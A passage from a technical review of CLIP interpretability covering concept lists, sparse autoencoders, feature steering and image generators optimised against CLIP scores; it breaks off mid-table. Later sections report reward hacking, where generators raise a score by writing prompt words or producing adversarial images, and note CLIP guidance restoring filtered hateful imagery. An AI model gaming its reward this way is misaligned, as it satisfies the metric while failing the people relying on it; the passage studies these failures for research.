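A list can also include concepts that are absent from the image. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's pictures of kimonos, although all of them showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues interpret this as a bias in CLIP or in the captions it was trained on. "Doll" could also be standing in for a posed figure in traditional dress. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a similar error in classifiers that use CLIP to detect concepts. They can mark an absent concept as present because the image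 shows its usual surroundings.

In a small study with twenty ImageNet pictures, participants found SpLiCE's words more informative and more relevant to the images than those of two earlier methods. These ratings show how well the words suit the pictures, which doesn't establish that CLIP relies on the same concepts.

*Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* introduces EXPLAIN-R, which takes its concepts from captions that a separate model writes for each image. When Peirone and colleagues replaced these concepts with the vocabulary words closest to the image in CLIP's own embedding space, agreement with CLIP's original predictions on ImageNet rose from 50.2% to 67.7%. This is some evidence that CLIP's own associations are a better guide to its behaviour than another model's captions.

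### A pizza and the word "pizza"

SpLiCE has only one entry for "pizza". CLIP often scores written words like the things they name, so a photograph of a pizza and a photograph of a sign that says "pizza" should both be close to that entry. The word could therefore appear with a similar weight in the concept lists for both photographs.

Other entries, such as "cheese" for the food or "sign" for the writing, might distinguish the two, but not reliably. The list could contain "pizza" and "menu" both for a pizza next to a menu and for a menu with the word "pizza" on it.

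Bhalla and colleagues give two relevant examples but no controlled test of how text in an image affects the list. For one COCO photograph, the list included the text on a sign. They conclude that CLIP prioritizes text over objects, but a single picture is weak evidence for that. In ImageNet's "face powder" class, the fifth most common concept was "benefit", a cosmetics brand whose name appears in the pictures. A reader who didn't know the brand couldn't tell from the list that "benefit" was written on the packaging.

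A proper test needs pictures that differ in only one respect. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to test learned concepts. In one example, a bird's belly is changed from plain to striped to check whether the matching features respond. For pizza, four versions of one scene would be enough: with the food, with the written word, with both and with neither. If "pizza" got about the same weight for the food alone as for the word alone, the list wouldn't distinguish between them. The SCAM photographs already cover part of this, because each exists with and without the word on the sticky note.

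Fitting a separate list with each of Materzyńska and colleagues' two projections might also help tell the food from the writing. The separation wouldn't be perfect, since their "forget to spell" projection didn't keep all written words out of generated images.

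## Do learned concept dictionaries describe CLIP better than a fixed word list?

SpLiCE can only describe an image with the words in its vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from CLIP's own activations, and people name the entries afterwards, so it can pick up things that have no common name. Learned dictionaries can reproduce what CLIP computes much more accurately than SpLiCE's short lists. But they may need hundreds of entries per image, and few of the names have been confirmed by changing what the model computes.

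### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input using only a few active units from a large set. Researchers call these units features. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the standard form:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

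Here x is the vector to explain, such as an image embedding. The encoder subtracts a learned offset, multiplies by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, which gives one activation per feature in z. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. These directions are the dictionary. SpLiCE searches for the best weights for each image separately, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one step.

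The invented photograph of a dog on grass had the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the dictionary has learned the directions "dog" (1, 0), "grass" (0, 1) and "park" (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder only took dot products with these directions, the activations would be 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Keeping only the largest, "park", reproduces the embedding exactly. Keeping "grass" as well gives (0.6, 1.6), which is much worse, because "park" already includes the grass. Training therefore has to adjust the encoder so that overlapping features don't count the same content twice.

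Without a limit on the active features, the autoencoder could use all of them for every image. One way to limit them is to add a penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal L(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Like SpLiCE's penalty, this has the side effect of shrinking the activations. With λ = 0.2 and only "park" active, the best activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

TopK autoencoders avoid the penalty by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero, but k is the same for every image. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) object in *SoftSAE* that a picture of a flying eagle then gets as many features as one of a happy man in sunglasses showing his lobsters. Their autoencoder adds a small network that predicts how many features each image needs.

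The hierarchical design, also called a Matryoshka autoencoder, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. Each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the input by itself, which should push general concepts into the small dictionaries and leave details to the larger ones.

### How a feature gets its name

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an autoencoder on the image embeddings of a CLIP ResNet-50. They named each feature c after the word whose text embedding is closest to the feature's direction p:

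$$s_c=\underset{v\in\mathcal V}{\arg\max}\;\cos\big(p_c,\,M_{\text{text}}(v)\big)$$

Each feature is named with a word from the vocabulary 𝒱, which holds the 20,000 most frequent English words. The name is the word CLIP would score highest for an embedding that contained only that feature. The best-fitting names included "turquoise", "striped" and "sunglasses". The images that most strongly activate the "asleep" feature show sleeping animals of various species.

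To test the names more broadly, Rao and colleagues showed people the top images for features whose names fitted well, moderately or badly, as measured by cosine similarity. People found the features more coherent than the original dimensions of CLIP's embedding. They found features with badly fitting names less coherent than the others, and some seemed to have no consistent meaning. A low cosine similarity is therefore a useful warning that a name may not mean much.

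The naming step still depends on a fixed word list. Two features were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those phrases to the vocabulary, each feature got the correct name. When they removed the word for bridges, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of these types. Someone who saw only the name "prague" would be misled about what the feature responds to.

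However, changing the vocabulary here only changes the labels. Unlike SpLiCE's weights, an autoencoder's activations stay the same whatever people call the features.

Rao and colleagues also compared their named features with human labels in a collection of scene photographs. They measured the overlap between the images the features selected and the correctly labelled ones, divided by the two sets' combined size. The features scored 18.3%, while searching for the label's text directly with CLIP scored 22.0%. This isn't a bad result, since the autoencoder had not learned from that collection, but the text search worked slightly better for finding an attribute that already has a name.

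This naming method works only for directions in the space that images share with text. Features from CLIP's hidden layers are outside that space, so researchers usually label them by looking at the images that activate them most. These labels have the same weakness as labels for single neurons, whose behaviour people predicted poorly on images that produced less extreme activations.

### Accuracy and the length of the list

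In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) used a publicly available autoencoder to reconstruct a ViT-B/32 model's class token in the last layer. This lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. In Peirone and colleagues' test, SpLiCE's short word lists lowered accuracy by about 19 points.

The autoencoder's description is much longer, though, with about 900 features active for an average ImageNet picture. SpLiCE's loss also disappears when its lists are long enough, so length may explain much of the difference. A reader also can't keep track of how 900 labels combine.

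Images may need more features than words do. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) found 300 to 700 active features per image patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in the language model GPT-2. The count was highest for patches near the centre of the image, where photographers tend to place the subject.

Learned features also keep most of the information a classifier needs. Rao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their named features and got 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for one trained on the original embedding. With ViT-B/16, the figures were 79.5% and 80.2%. These results are good evidence about the features, but they don't show whether the names fit, because shuffling the names wouldn't change the accuracy.

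### Training CLIP to be sparse

Qin and colleagues' method builds sparsity into CLIP from the start. They made the final projection 72 times wider, giving the embedding 55,296 dimensions, and set negative values to zero. Training still used the ordinary contrastive loss, without a decoder or reconstruction error. The method needs both changes, because every dimension stayed active when they only widened the embedding, and accuracy fell when they only removed negative values.

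The number of active features also depended on the temperature. Qin and colleagues set a minimum of 0.02 for one model and 0.025 for another, called Sparse+, while the original CLIP's temperature fell to 0.01. A higher minimum gave fewer active features, but a minimum of 0.05 clearly hurt accuracy in smaller experiments. Qin and colleagues have no complete explanation for this.

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse | Sparse+ |
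|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average over six classification datasets | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Finding the right photograph for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the right caption for a photograph | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

All three are ViT-L/14 models trained on the same 2.2 billion image-text pairs. Sparsity barely hurt classification, but it did hurt matching photographs with full captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly capture an image's main subject, while COCO's captions usually mention several subjects. This would be a drawback when scoring images against detailed prompts.

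The features are easier to name because they respond to both images and text. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder to find which activated each feature most. The images that most strongly activate the "dog" feature include photographs, logos and pictures of written words, much like those for OpenAI's multimodal neurons. Autoencoders trained on an existing CLIP model don't usually learn features that respond to both images and text. Qin and colleagues report that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP's image and text embeddings together and found that most features responded only to images or only to text.

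A feature's meaning can change completely during training. One feature responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another responded first to red fruit and assorted animals, then to rose hips and finally to the dog rose, the plant that bears them. The name given to a feature therefore applies only to a particular version of a model.

They also don't apply to OpenAI's CLIP, because Qin and colleagues trained new models instead of explaining an existing one. The wider projection also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy comes from sparsity and how much from the extra size.

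### Do the features match what people see?

Researchers often judge a dictionary by checking whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another, as the Clarity Score does. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a similar "monosemanticity" score, which gives more weight to images with higher activations.

Qin and colleagues used a version of the Clarity Score. Sparse+ scored 0.559 on ImageNet, compared with 0.519 and 0.521 for two public autoencoders and a baseline of 0.485 for the dataset itself. The differences are small, and the score uses similarities from OpenAI's CLIP, which are unreliable when the images contain text.

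Klotz and colleagues found that the monosemanticity score, averaged over a whole dictionary, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from one with random weights, or even from random activations. A good average therefore isn't evidence that training found meaningful concepts. The score was designed for single features, so it may still help to compare two of them.

Their alternative uses labels written by people. They trained autoencoders on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of everyday COCO scenes and of bird photographs labelled with attributes such as belly pattern. For each attribute, an algorithm picks up to three features that together are active on as many images with the attribute, and as few without it, as possible. A feature counts as active if its activation is above zero, so a name that fits only the images that activate the feature most strongly would score poorly.

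Matching an attribute to several features deals with splitting, where one concept is spread over several features. If "bridge" has split into arch bridges and suspension bridges, the two features together still match it. However, the algorithm counts the attribute as present when any of the chosen features is active. This doesn't work for Klotz and colleagues' own example, a "striped belly" split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, because a plain belly would also count as striped.

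Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a general feature stays inactive on images that a more specific feature already covers. In the invented example, the "dog" feature would stay inactive on a picture of a dog in a park because the "park" feature covers it. Filtering by the "dog" feature would miss that picture, even though every image it did select would fit the label "dog".

A feature could also match an attribute because it responds to something that often appears with that attribute. To check this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. Features matched to the new attribute should switch on, and those matched to the old one should switch off. Suppose the "spotted" features switch on in 40% of the pairs and off in 5%, while the "plain" features switch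 off in 30% and on in 5%. The score is then (0.40 − 0.05) + (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.60.

Trained autoencoders clearly passed this test, and untrained ones scored close to zero. The table shows the main designs' results on birds, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

| Design | What limits the active features | Size with the best match to labels | Response to edits in larger dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
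| TopK | a fixed number per image | 2,048 | falls sharply |
| BatchTopK | a fixed total per batch of images | 512 | falls along with the match |
| JumpReLU | a learned threshold for each feature | 4,096 | roughly stable |
| Matryoshka | nested dictionaries | 256 | falls along with the match |

With TopK, a larger dictionary can fit the labels better while its features respond less reliably to changes in the attribute itself. This result matters most for choosing a dictionary. On COCO, the Matryoshka design kept improving up to 2,048 features but scored lower overall than the others.

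Linear classifiers trained on the original embeddings matched the labels much better than any of the dictionaries did. So CLIP encodes these attributes, but the autoencoders don't have separate features for many of them.

### Would another training run find the same concepts?

Small changes in a learned dictionary's sparsity, size or random starting weights can produce very different features with about the same reconstruction error. Rocchi and colleagues therefore compared learned dictionaries with concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict human-labelled concepts and then use them to classify the image. They used a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2 rather than CLIP, so their results are only indirect evidence about CLIP.

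First they measured how much of the labelled concepts' directions could be rebuilt by adding up directions from a dictionary. For the vision transformer on ImageNet, the figure was 1.3% with a trained autoencoder and 91.4% with a random one. Random directions can cover more of the space, so a dictionary that can rebuild a human concept hasn't necessarily learned it.

The trained autoencoder did better on other measures. Its activations predicted 76% of the variation in the labelled concepts' activations, compared with 20% for the random one. But its individual features did not correspond closely to the labelled concepts. When Rocchi and colleagues paired each learned feature with its closest labelled concept and compared the 20 most active on each image, the agreement was only 0.17 out of 1.

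These figures changed very little over three runs with different random seeds. This partly answers the worry about unstable dictionaries, because it suggests that different runs capture about the same amount of information about human concepts. It doesn't help someone who wants to rely on a particular feature, because that feature might not exist in the next run.

A smaller dictionary may help. Rocchi and colleagues got the best balance with about twice as many features as input dimensions, and Klotz and colleagues also recommend moderate sizes. Joseph and colleagues used 64 times as many features as input dimensions, but they were describing a hidden layer on all of ImageNet, and a collection of birds probably needs fewer concepts.

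Another option is to fix the concepts before training. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* for the prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5, but those embeddings came from the T5 text encoder, not CLIP.

### Steering CLIP with one feature

If a feature represents a concept, raising its activation should raise the probability CLIP gives that concept. Joseph and colleagues tested this on features from the last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32. They set one feature to a very high value in every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. It is about 1 if the feature moves all the probability to one word, and about 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten words.

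Of 12,000 features, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.1, and roughly 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. The "dragon" feature moved it to "dragon", while an "apache" feature raised the probability of "aircraft", "aviation", "rescue" and other words associated with helicopters. The remaining 89% either had little effect or spread the probability over many words, sometimes thousands.

Some of those features may still represent something. The word list may not include the right name, or the feature may work only in combination with others. The high setting may also push CLIP into a state that no real image produces. For the same reason, a successful result shows that a feature can change the answer, but not how much it contributes on an ordinary photograph.

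About the same share of CLIP's original neurons was steerable, but the features reached far more of the vocabulary. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features reached about 550 words and the neurons about 50. This advantage comes from the dictionary's size, which is 64 times that of the layer it describes, because a given feature is no more likely to be steerable than a given neuron. A high score also doesn't guarantee a coherent meaning, since a feature that raised "carrot" and "organization" equally would pass.

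### Removing groups of features

Joseph and colleagues also looked for features that respond to misleading text. They added words to ImageNet pictures, picked the features whose average activation rose by more than a set amount, and included others with similar directions. They then set the resulting 495 of 49,152 features to zero.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT's photographs | Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs |
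|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Features set to zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Joseph and colleagues' method, used on its own, beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT's collection, though they call their results state of the art. That collection is so small that one percentage point is about one photograph. The method's gain on RTA-100 is smaller than the 15 to 18 points Liu and colleagues typically got on larger collections by suppressing whole attention heads, although the two groups tested different models.

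In a third experiment, Joseph and colleagues removed features for blond hair from a classifier that tended to confuse hair colour with gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, while removing original neurons chosen in the same way didn't help. On Waterbirds, removing background features raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to only 24.6%, or to 36.6% if they accepted some loss of accuracy in the other groups.

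These interventions on CLIP support the claim that certain groups of features carry information about written words or hair colour. But the researchers chose the features by comparing images with and without the attribute, rather than by looking up features named "text" or "blond", so the results don't show that automatic names are accurate enough for choosing features.

### Which names have causal support

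Rao and colleagues trained a Waterbirds classifier that uses five named features for each class, then kept only the features whose names related to birds. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% for landbirds on water and from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land. Removing the bird features instead lowered both to under 29%. The names were good enough to separate birds from backgrounds, at least for the few features this classifier used. However, the edit changed only the new classifier, so CLIP's embedding and its image-text scores stayed the same.

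Qin and colleagues ran the most direct test of feature names at scale. They connected Sparse+ to a language model and asked it for the main subject of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They ran the correct label through the text encoder, found the features it activated most and set these to zero in the image's representation. They then raised the top features for a different, randomly chosen label. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the random one. Changing one or two features worked best, because strong changes to many features often made the language model produce abnormally long, broken answers.

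That is good causal evidence for the names in a model built to be sparse. For the original CLIP, comparable evidence exists only for the minority of features that passed the steering test and for groups that researchers selected with labelled or altered images. Klotz and colleagues edited photographs and found that some features follow the attribute people had matched them to. But their test changes the image and measures the features, so it can't show whether CLIP's score depends on them.

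For most named features in an ordinary CLIP model, the name is still a guess based on a nearby word or a few top images. So anyone explaining why a generated picture scored highly for "dragon" should set the "dragon" feature to zero and check whether the score falls. If it doesn't, other features or a word written in the picture may be responsible, and SpLiCE's shorter list would be at least as useful as a first guess.

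## What happens when an image generator is optimised against a CLIP score?

Drawing an object in a picture or writing its name there can raise the picture's CLIP score for that object. This matters most when software keeps changing a picture to raise its score for "dragon", because the word may be easier to draw than a dragon.

The score is a sum of contributions from attention heads, so a gradient step can raise the contributions of object heads and reading heads together. Suppose one unit of change to the dragon raises the score by 0.001, and one unit of change to the letters raises it by 0.003. A gradient step changes each in proportion to its effect, so the letters change three times as much as the dragon. Each unit of change to the letters also adds three times as much to the score, so the letters account for nine tenths of the gain.

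So images optimised against a CLIP score should often contain words from the prompt, especially when the prompt describes nothing easy to draw. Removing the spelling information from the score should make these words less prominent.

### Following the gradient

The simplest kind of CLIP guidance optimises one picture at a time. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) uses a generator called VQGAN, which turns a grid of numbers z into an image. The software decodes z, embeds the resulting image with CLIP and measures how far that embedding is from the prompt's. It then works backwards through both networks to find how each number in z should change to reduce that distance. It adjusts the numbers slightly, leaving both networks' weights unchanged, and repeats all these steps 400 times.

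The loss being reduced is

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{i} z_i^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two embeddings, measured along the surface of the sphere they lie on. The second term keeps the values in z small, which removed patches of unwanted texture.

*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) uses no generator. It builds each picture from curved strokes, usually 256 of them, and uses the gradient to adjust each stroke's position, thickness and colour over 250 steps.

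Both methods score several altered copies of the picture at each step and combine the results. CLIPDraw tilts and crops the copies at random. When Frans and colleagues left out these changes, the drawings scored highly but were nonsense to people. These were adversarial images, which score highly because of patterns people can't recognise. Such patterns often depend on the exact arrangement of pixels, so a small tilt can spoil them.

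A written word usually stays readable when tilted or cropped, so this defence does little to prevent writing in the image. VQGAN-CLIP also flips some copies left to right, which reverses the letters and might discourage text. Comparing runs with and without the flips would be an easy test of this.

### Words in the pictures

Words from the prompt appeared in CLIPDraw's pictures. The drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" has letters resembling "Yeti" in one corner, and the one for "Third Eye" has both words scattered across it. The drawing for "Hashtag" contained the word many times. Frans and colleagues then penalised similarity to the phrase "Words and text", with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the main prompt. The new drawing, which started from the same random strokes, had fewer words and a set of faces like those on social media.

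These examples were chosen to illustrate the behaviour, so we can't tell from them how common it is. Negative prompts often had a negligible effect. The "Hashtag" result suggests that the writing contributed to the score, but penalising a phrase also changes the objective in other ways.

Materzyńska and colleagues ran a much better test with VQGAN, using two projections they had trained, one to keep spelling information and one to remove it. They generated images for 1,000 English words and 1,000 nonsense strings, changing only whether the software compared the original embeddings or one of the two projected versions.

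Text-recognition software then checked the images for writing. A detection counted if the word covered more than 10% of the picture and shared at least two letters with the prompt. Detections were 25.43% more frequent with the "learn to spell" projection than with the original CLIP, and the gap between "learn to spell" and "forget to spell" was 54.92%. If both figures are percentage points, as seems likely, removing the spelling information lowered the detection rate by about 29 points compared with the original CLIP.

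Two shared letters is a loose criterion, and some detections probably had little to do with the prompt. But the criterion was the same for all three versions, so it doesn't easily explain the differences between them. Damage to CLIP from the projection might explain why removing the spelling directions produced fewer words, but it wouldn't be expected to produce more words when the projection kept those directions.

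With the original CLIP, nonsense strings were more likely than real words to produce images containing writing, presumably because a string like "vfnpcd" has nothing to draw, which fits the prediction about such prompts. For real words such as "peas" and "police", the images showed the subject and some of the letters. The "forget to spell" images still showed the subject, but without the letters.

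The separation was incomplete. Some "forget to spell" images still contained marks that resembled writing, though less like the Latin alphabet, and a few prompt words remained. A low text detection rate also isn't sufficient evidence of success. When Materzyńska and colleagues trained this projection without the penalty that keeps it nearly orthogonal, every image came out as the same red pattern, which contained no words.

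### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step it predicts the average μ and variance Σ of a slightly cleaner image, then draws the next image from that range. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, added CLIP guidance by moving the average in the direction that raises the match with the caption c:

$$\hat\mu(x_t\mid c)=\mu(x_t\mid c)+k\,\Sigma(x_t\mid c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big\langle M_{\text{image}}(x_t),M_{\text{text}}(c)\big\rangle$$

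Here x_t is the current noisy image and k sets the guidance strength. Suppose the model predicts an average of 0.50 for one pixel, with a variance of 0.01. If the gradient is 3 and k is 2, guidance moves the average to 0.56. The shift is largest where the model's prediction is least certain, because the variance Σ multiplies the gradient.

Ordinary CLIP was never trained on noisy, half-finished images, so its gradients on them can be poor. Nichol and colleagues therefore trained a new CLIP on noisy images. It worked better than the public CLIP models and didn't need altered copies of each image.

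They compared this with classifier-free guidance, which doesn't use a CLIP score. The generator predicts the noise ε twice, once with the caption and once with an empty caption ∅, and the software exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)+k\,\big(\varepsilon(x_t\mid c)-\varepsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

Strengthening either CLIP guidance or classifier-free guidance generally improves the match with the caption but makes the images less like real photographs as a group. For the same loss of resemblance to real photographs, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score far more than classifier-free guidance did. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial images for the CLIP model that did the scoring. They asked people to compare pairs of images, 1,000 times for realism and 1,000 times for the match with the caption, and converted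 the choices into Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins.

| What people judged | No guidance | CLIP guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | −89 | −73 | 83 |
| Match with caption | −106 | 29 | 111 |

By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for matching the caption. The CLIP score therefore ranked the two methods in the wrong order. But people would also prefer CLIP guidance to no guidance about 69% of the time for matching the caption, so some of the increase in score reflected better pictures.

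These ratings show that the score rose for reasons people didn't value, but not that the images were adversarial. The reasons might include hidden pixel patterns, associated objects or writing. The scoring model was OpenAI's public ViT-B/16, whereas the guiding model was larger and trained on noisy images, so any trick would have to work on both. That is plausible, since they shared half of their training data and had the same kind of loss. It would also be expected if the trick relied on a weakness common to CLIP models, such as their response to written words.

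Crowson and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they asked people to rate how well images matched twelve prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. GLIDE scored 3.3 with CLIP guidance and 2.3 with classifier-free guidance, while VQGAN-CLIP scored 4.6. They knew from experience what kinds of prompt suited these methods, and many of the prompts asked for art rather than photographs. They had access only to the smaller public GLIDE, which OpenAI had trained on filtered images without people. The CLIP model that guided it was trained on a wider range of images. CLIP guidance may therefore help most when the generator was trained on few images of the subject.

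Guiding a generator with CLIP can also restore content that its developers tried to leave out. OpenAI removed pictures of people and some violent images and hate symbols from the training data for the small GLIDE model. When Nichol and colleagues guided the model with a CLIP trained on unfiltered data, it produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. CLIP can move a generator's output towards a subject missing from its training data by directing every step of generation.

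### The apple that survived its label

If guidance raises an image's CLIP score by adding the word "iPod" to the image, one might expect the resulting embedding to describe an iPod. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) introduces unCLIP, a system that can check this. Its decoder is a diffusion model trained to generate images from CLIP image embeddings. Features that stay the same across several images generated from one embedding should be contained in that embedding.

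Given a photograph of a Granny Smith apple with a note reading "iPod" and three possible labels, CLIP assigned 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". Yet the decoder usually generated apples and never generated an iPod. When the note read "pizza", CLIP still assigned 94.33% to "Granny Smith".

The percentages exaggerate the mistake. At CLIP's usual temperature, a difference of only about 0.085 between the two scores is enough to produce them, so the embedding may have moved only moderately.

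The score also uses very little of the embedding. In an invented example, an image embedding is (0.26, 0.32, 0.91), "apple" is (1, 0, 0) and "iPod" is (0, 1, 0). The image scores 0.26 for "apple" and higher, 0.32, for "iPod". The third number accounts for 83% of the embedding's squared length but affects neither score. It could represent a round green object beside a piece of paper, and a photograph of a real iPod would have a different third number. A decoder that uses all three numbers can therefore tell the two photographs apart.

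Ramesh and colleagues' embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lies in about 319 directions. Choosing among three labels depends only on the differences between their scores, so it uses just two directions. When the researchers rebuilt pictures from the main directions of variation, the first directions gave the general kind of object, such as food and perhaps a container, and later ones added details such as tomatoes and a bottle.

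The apple test is a single striking example, and the paper gives no count of the pictures. Ramesh and colleagues usually draw variations from the original photograph's embedding and noise recovered from that photograph. If they did the same here, some of the apple's shape could have come from the noise rather than the embedding. Azuma and Matsui's learned prefix is independent evidence for the same conclusion, because it recovered many correct labels from unchanged embeddings of attacked images.

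A CLIP score with one prompt constrains the image's embedding along only one direction. During optimisation, a picture can therefore lose its background, realism or variety without penalty, as long as the score doesn't fall.

In unCLIP, one version of the network that turns captions into image embeddings takes a desired CLIP score as an extra input. Drawing this number from the top half of ordinary scores helped. The researchers also tried drawing it from above the 70th, 85th and 95th percentiles, but the 50th percentile cutoff worked best in every experiment.

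### Training the generator on a reward

Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights instead of one picture. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each denoising step as an action and gave a reward r for the finished image. Their method, DDPO, estimates how to change the weights θ from

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

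where x with index 0 is the finished image. The update makes the steps that led to a highly rewarded picture more likely. It needs only the value of the reward, so the judge can be any program, including one whose gradient is unavailable.

A CLIP score can serve as this reward, or as the target of methods that do use its gradient. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised a generator for CLIP alone and tracked three other scores. ICT also measures how well image and text agree, while HPS and HP estimate human preference.

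| Score | At the start | After 200 steps | After 300 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.29 | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.77 | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.26 | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.78 | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Predicted preference barely fell as the CLIP score rose by the first 3.4%. After that, the CLIP score kept rising while both preference scores fell. This is the usual pattern of reward hacking, in which a generator raises a score by exploiting its flaws, although here the preference scores come from other models rather than human judges. The rise in ICT also suggests that the images may really have matched the prompt better while becoming less attractive.

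HPS began as a CLIP model, so the fall in its score shows that fine-tuning changed what it scores. Ba and colleagues measured how often each model correctly predicts which of two pictures people prefer. Plain CLIP was right 60.3% of the time and HPS 72.9%, where guessing would give 50%. ICT and HP reached about 88%, but ICT and one of the two test collections came from the group's own earlier work.

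A score that predicts people's preferences better can still be a poor target for optimisation. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with HPS as the reward. The colours became vivid and then unrealistically saturated, and the pictures matched the prompt less well. The scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. HPS was trained on people's comparisons of pictures that generators ordinarily produce, and optimisation makes the pictures less like those.

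### Which failures come from CLIP?

Of these failures, only the writing in the VQGAN images has a demonstrated cause inside CLIP. When Materzyńska and colleagues changed the spelling directions in CLIP's final embedding, the amount of writing changed too. Because they intervened at that stage, their result doesn't show which attention heads put the spelling information into the embedding.

A similar failure in Black and colleagues' work is harder to trace. They had the chat model LLaVA describe each of Stable Diffusion's pictures, and used the similarity between the description and the prompt as the reward. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing that many animals.

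This is to be expected from a judge that reads well but counts badly. LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder, zero-shot CLIP counts poorly, and the head that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled as counting has descriptions that mix groups of subjects with numerals. But LLaVA also contains a language model, which could have given too much weight to the writing by itself, and suppressing heads that respond to text has had only small effects in other chat models. The case shows that the judge was vulnerable to a typographic attack, and CLIP's heads are a plausible but untested explanation.

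Some of CLIPDraw's odder pictures also have more than one possible explanation. The prompt "Fast Food" produced hamburgers, a McDonald's logo and two joggers. The Japanese word for "bicycle" produced something like a map screenshot with a Japanese-looking character. Both results are consistent with neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to loose associations or to the region a script comes from. But CLIP's text encoder may have combined two meanings of "fast" or failed to capture the meaning of the Japanese word.

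The cause can also be the preferences of the people who supplied the ratings. Black and colleagues trained another generator to score highly on the LAION aesthetics predictor, and its animal pictures changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. The predictor is a linear model on CLIP embeddings, so like a CLIP score it measures how far an image's embedding lies along one direction. That direction was fitted to 176,000 human ratings, in which the highest-rated pictures were mostly artwork. The raters' preference explains the generator's change in style without any reference to CLIP's neurons or heads.

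When the generator was trained with LLaVA's descriptions, nearly all its pictures also became more cartoon-like. Black and colleagues suggest that cartoons of dolphins riding bicycles are more common than photographs of them in the generator's training data, or that LLaVA recognises cartoons more easily. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Distorted bodies and objects probably don't have a CLIP-specific cause. Hong and colleagues found duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and merged figures with every reward they tried, including an object detector, a multimodal language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and HPS. They then collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as distorted, and checked whether each reward scored the other image higher.

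| Reward | Preferred the clean picture | Tie | Preferred the distorted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
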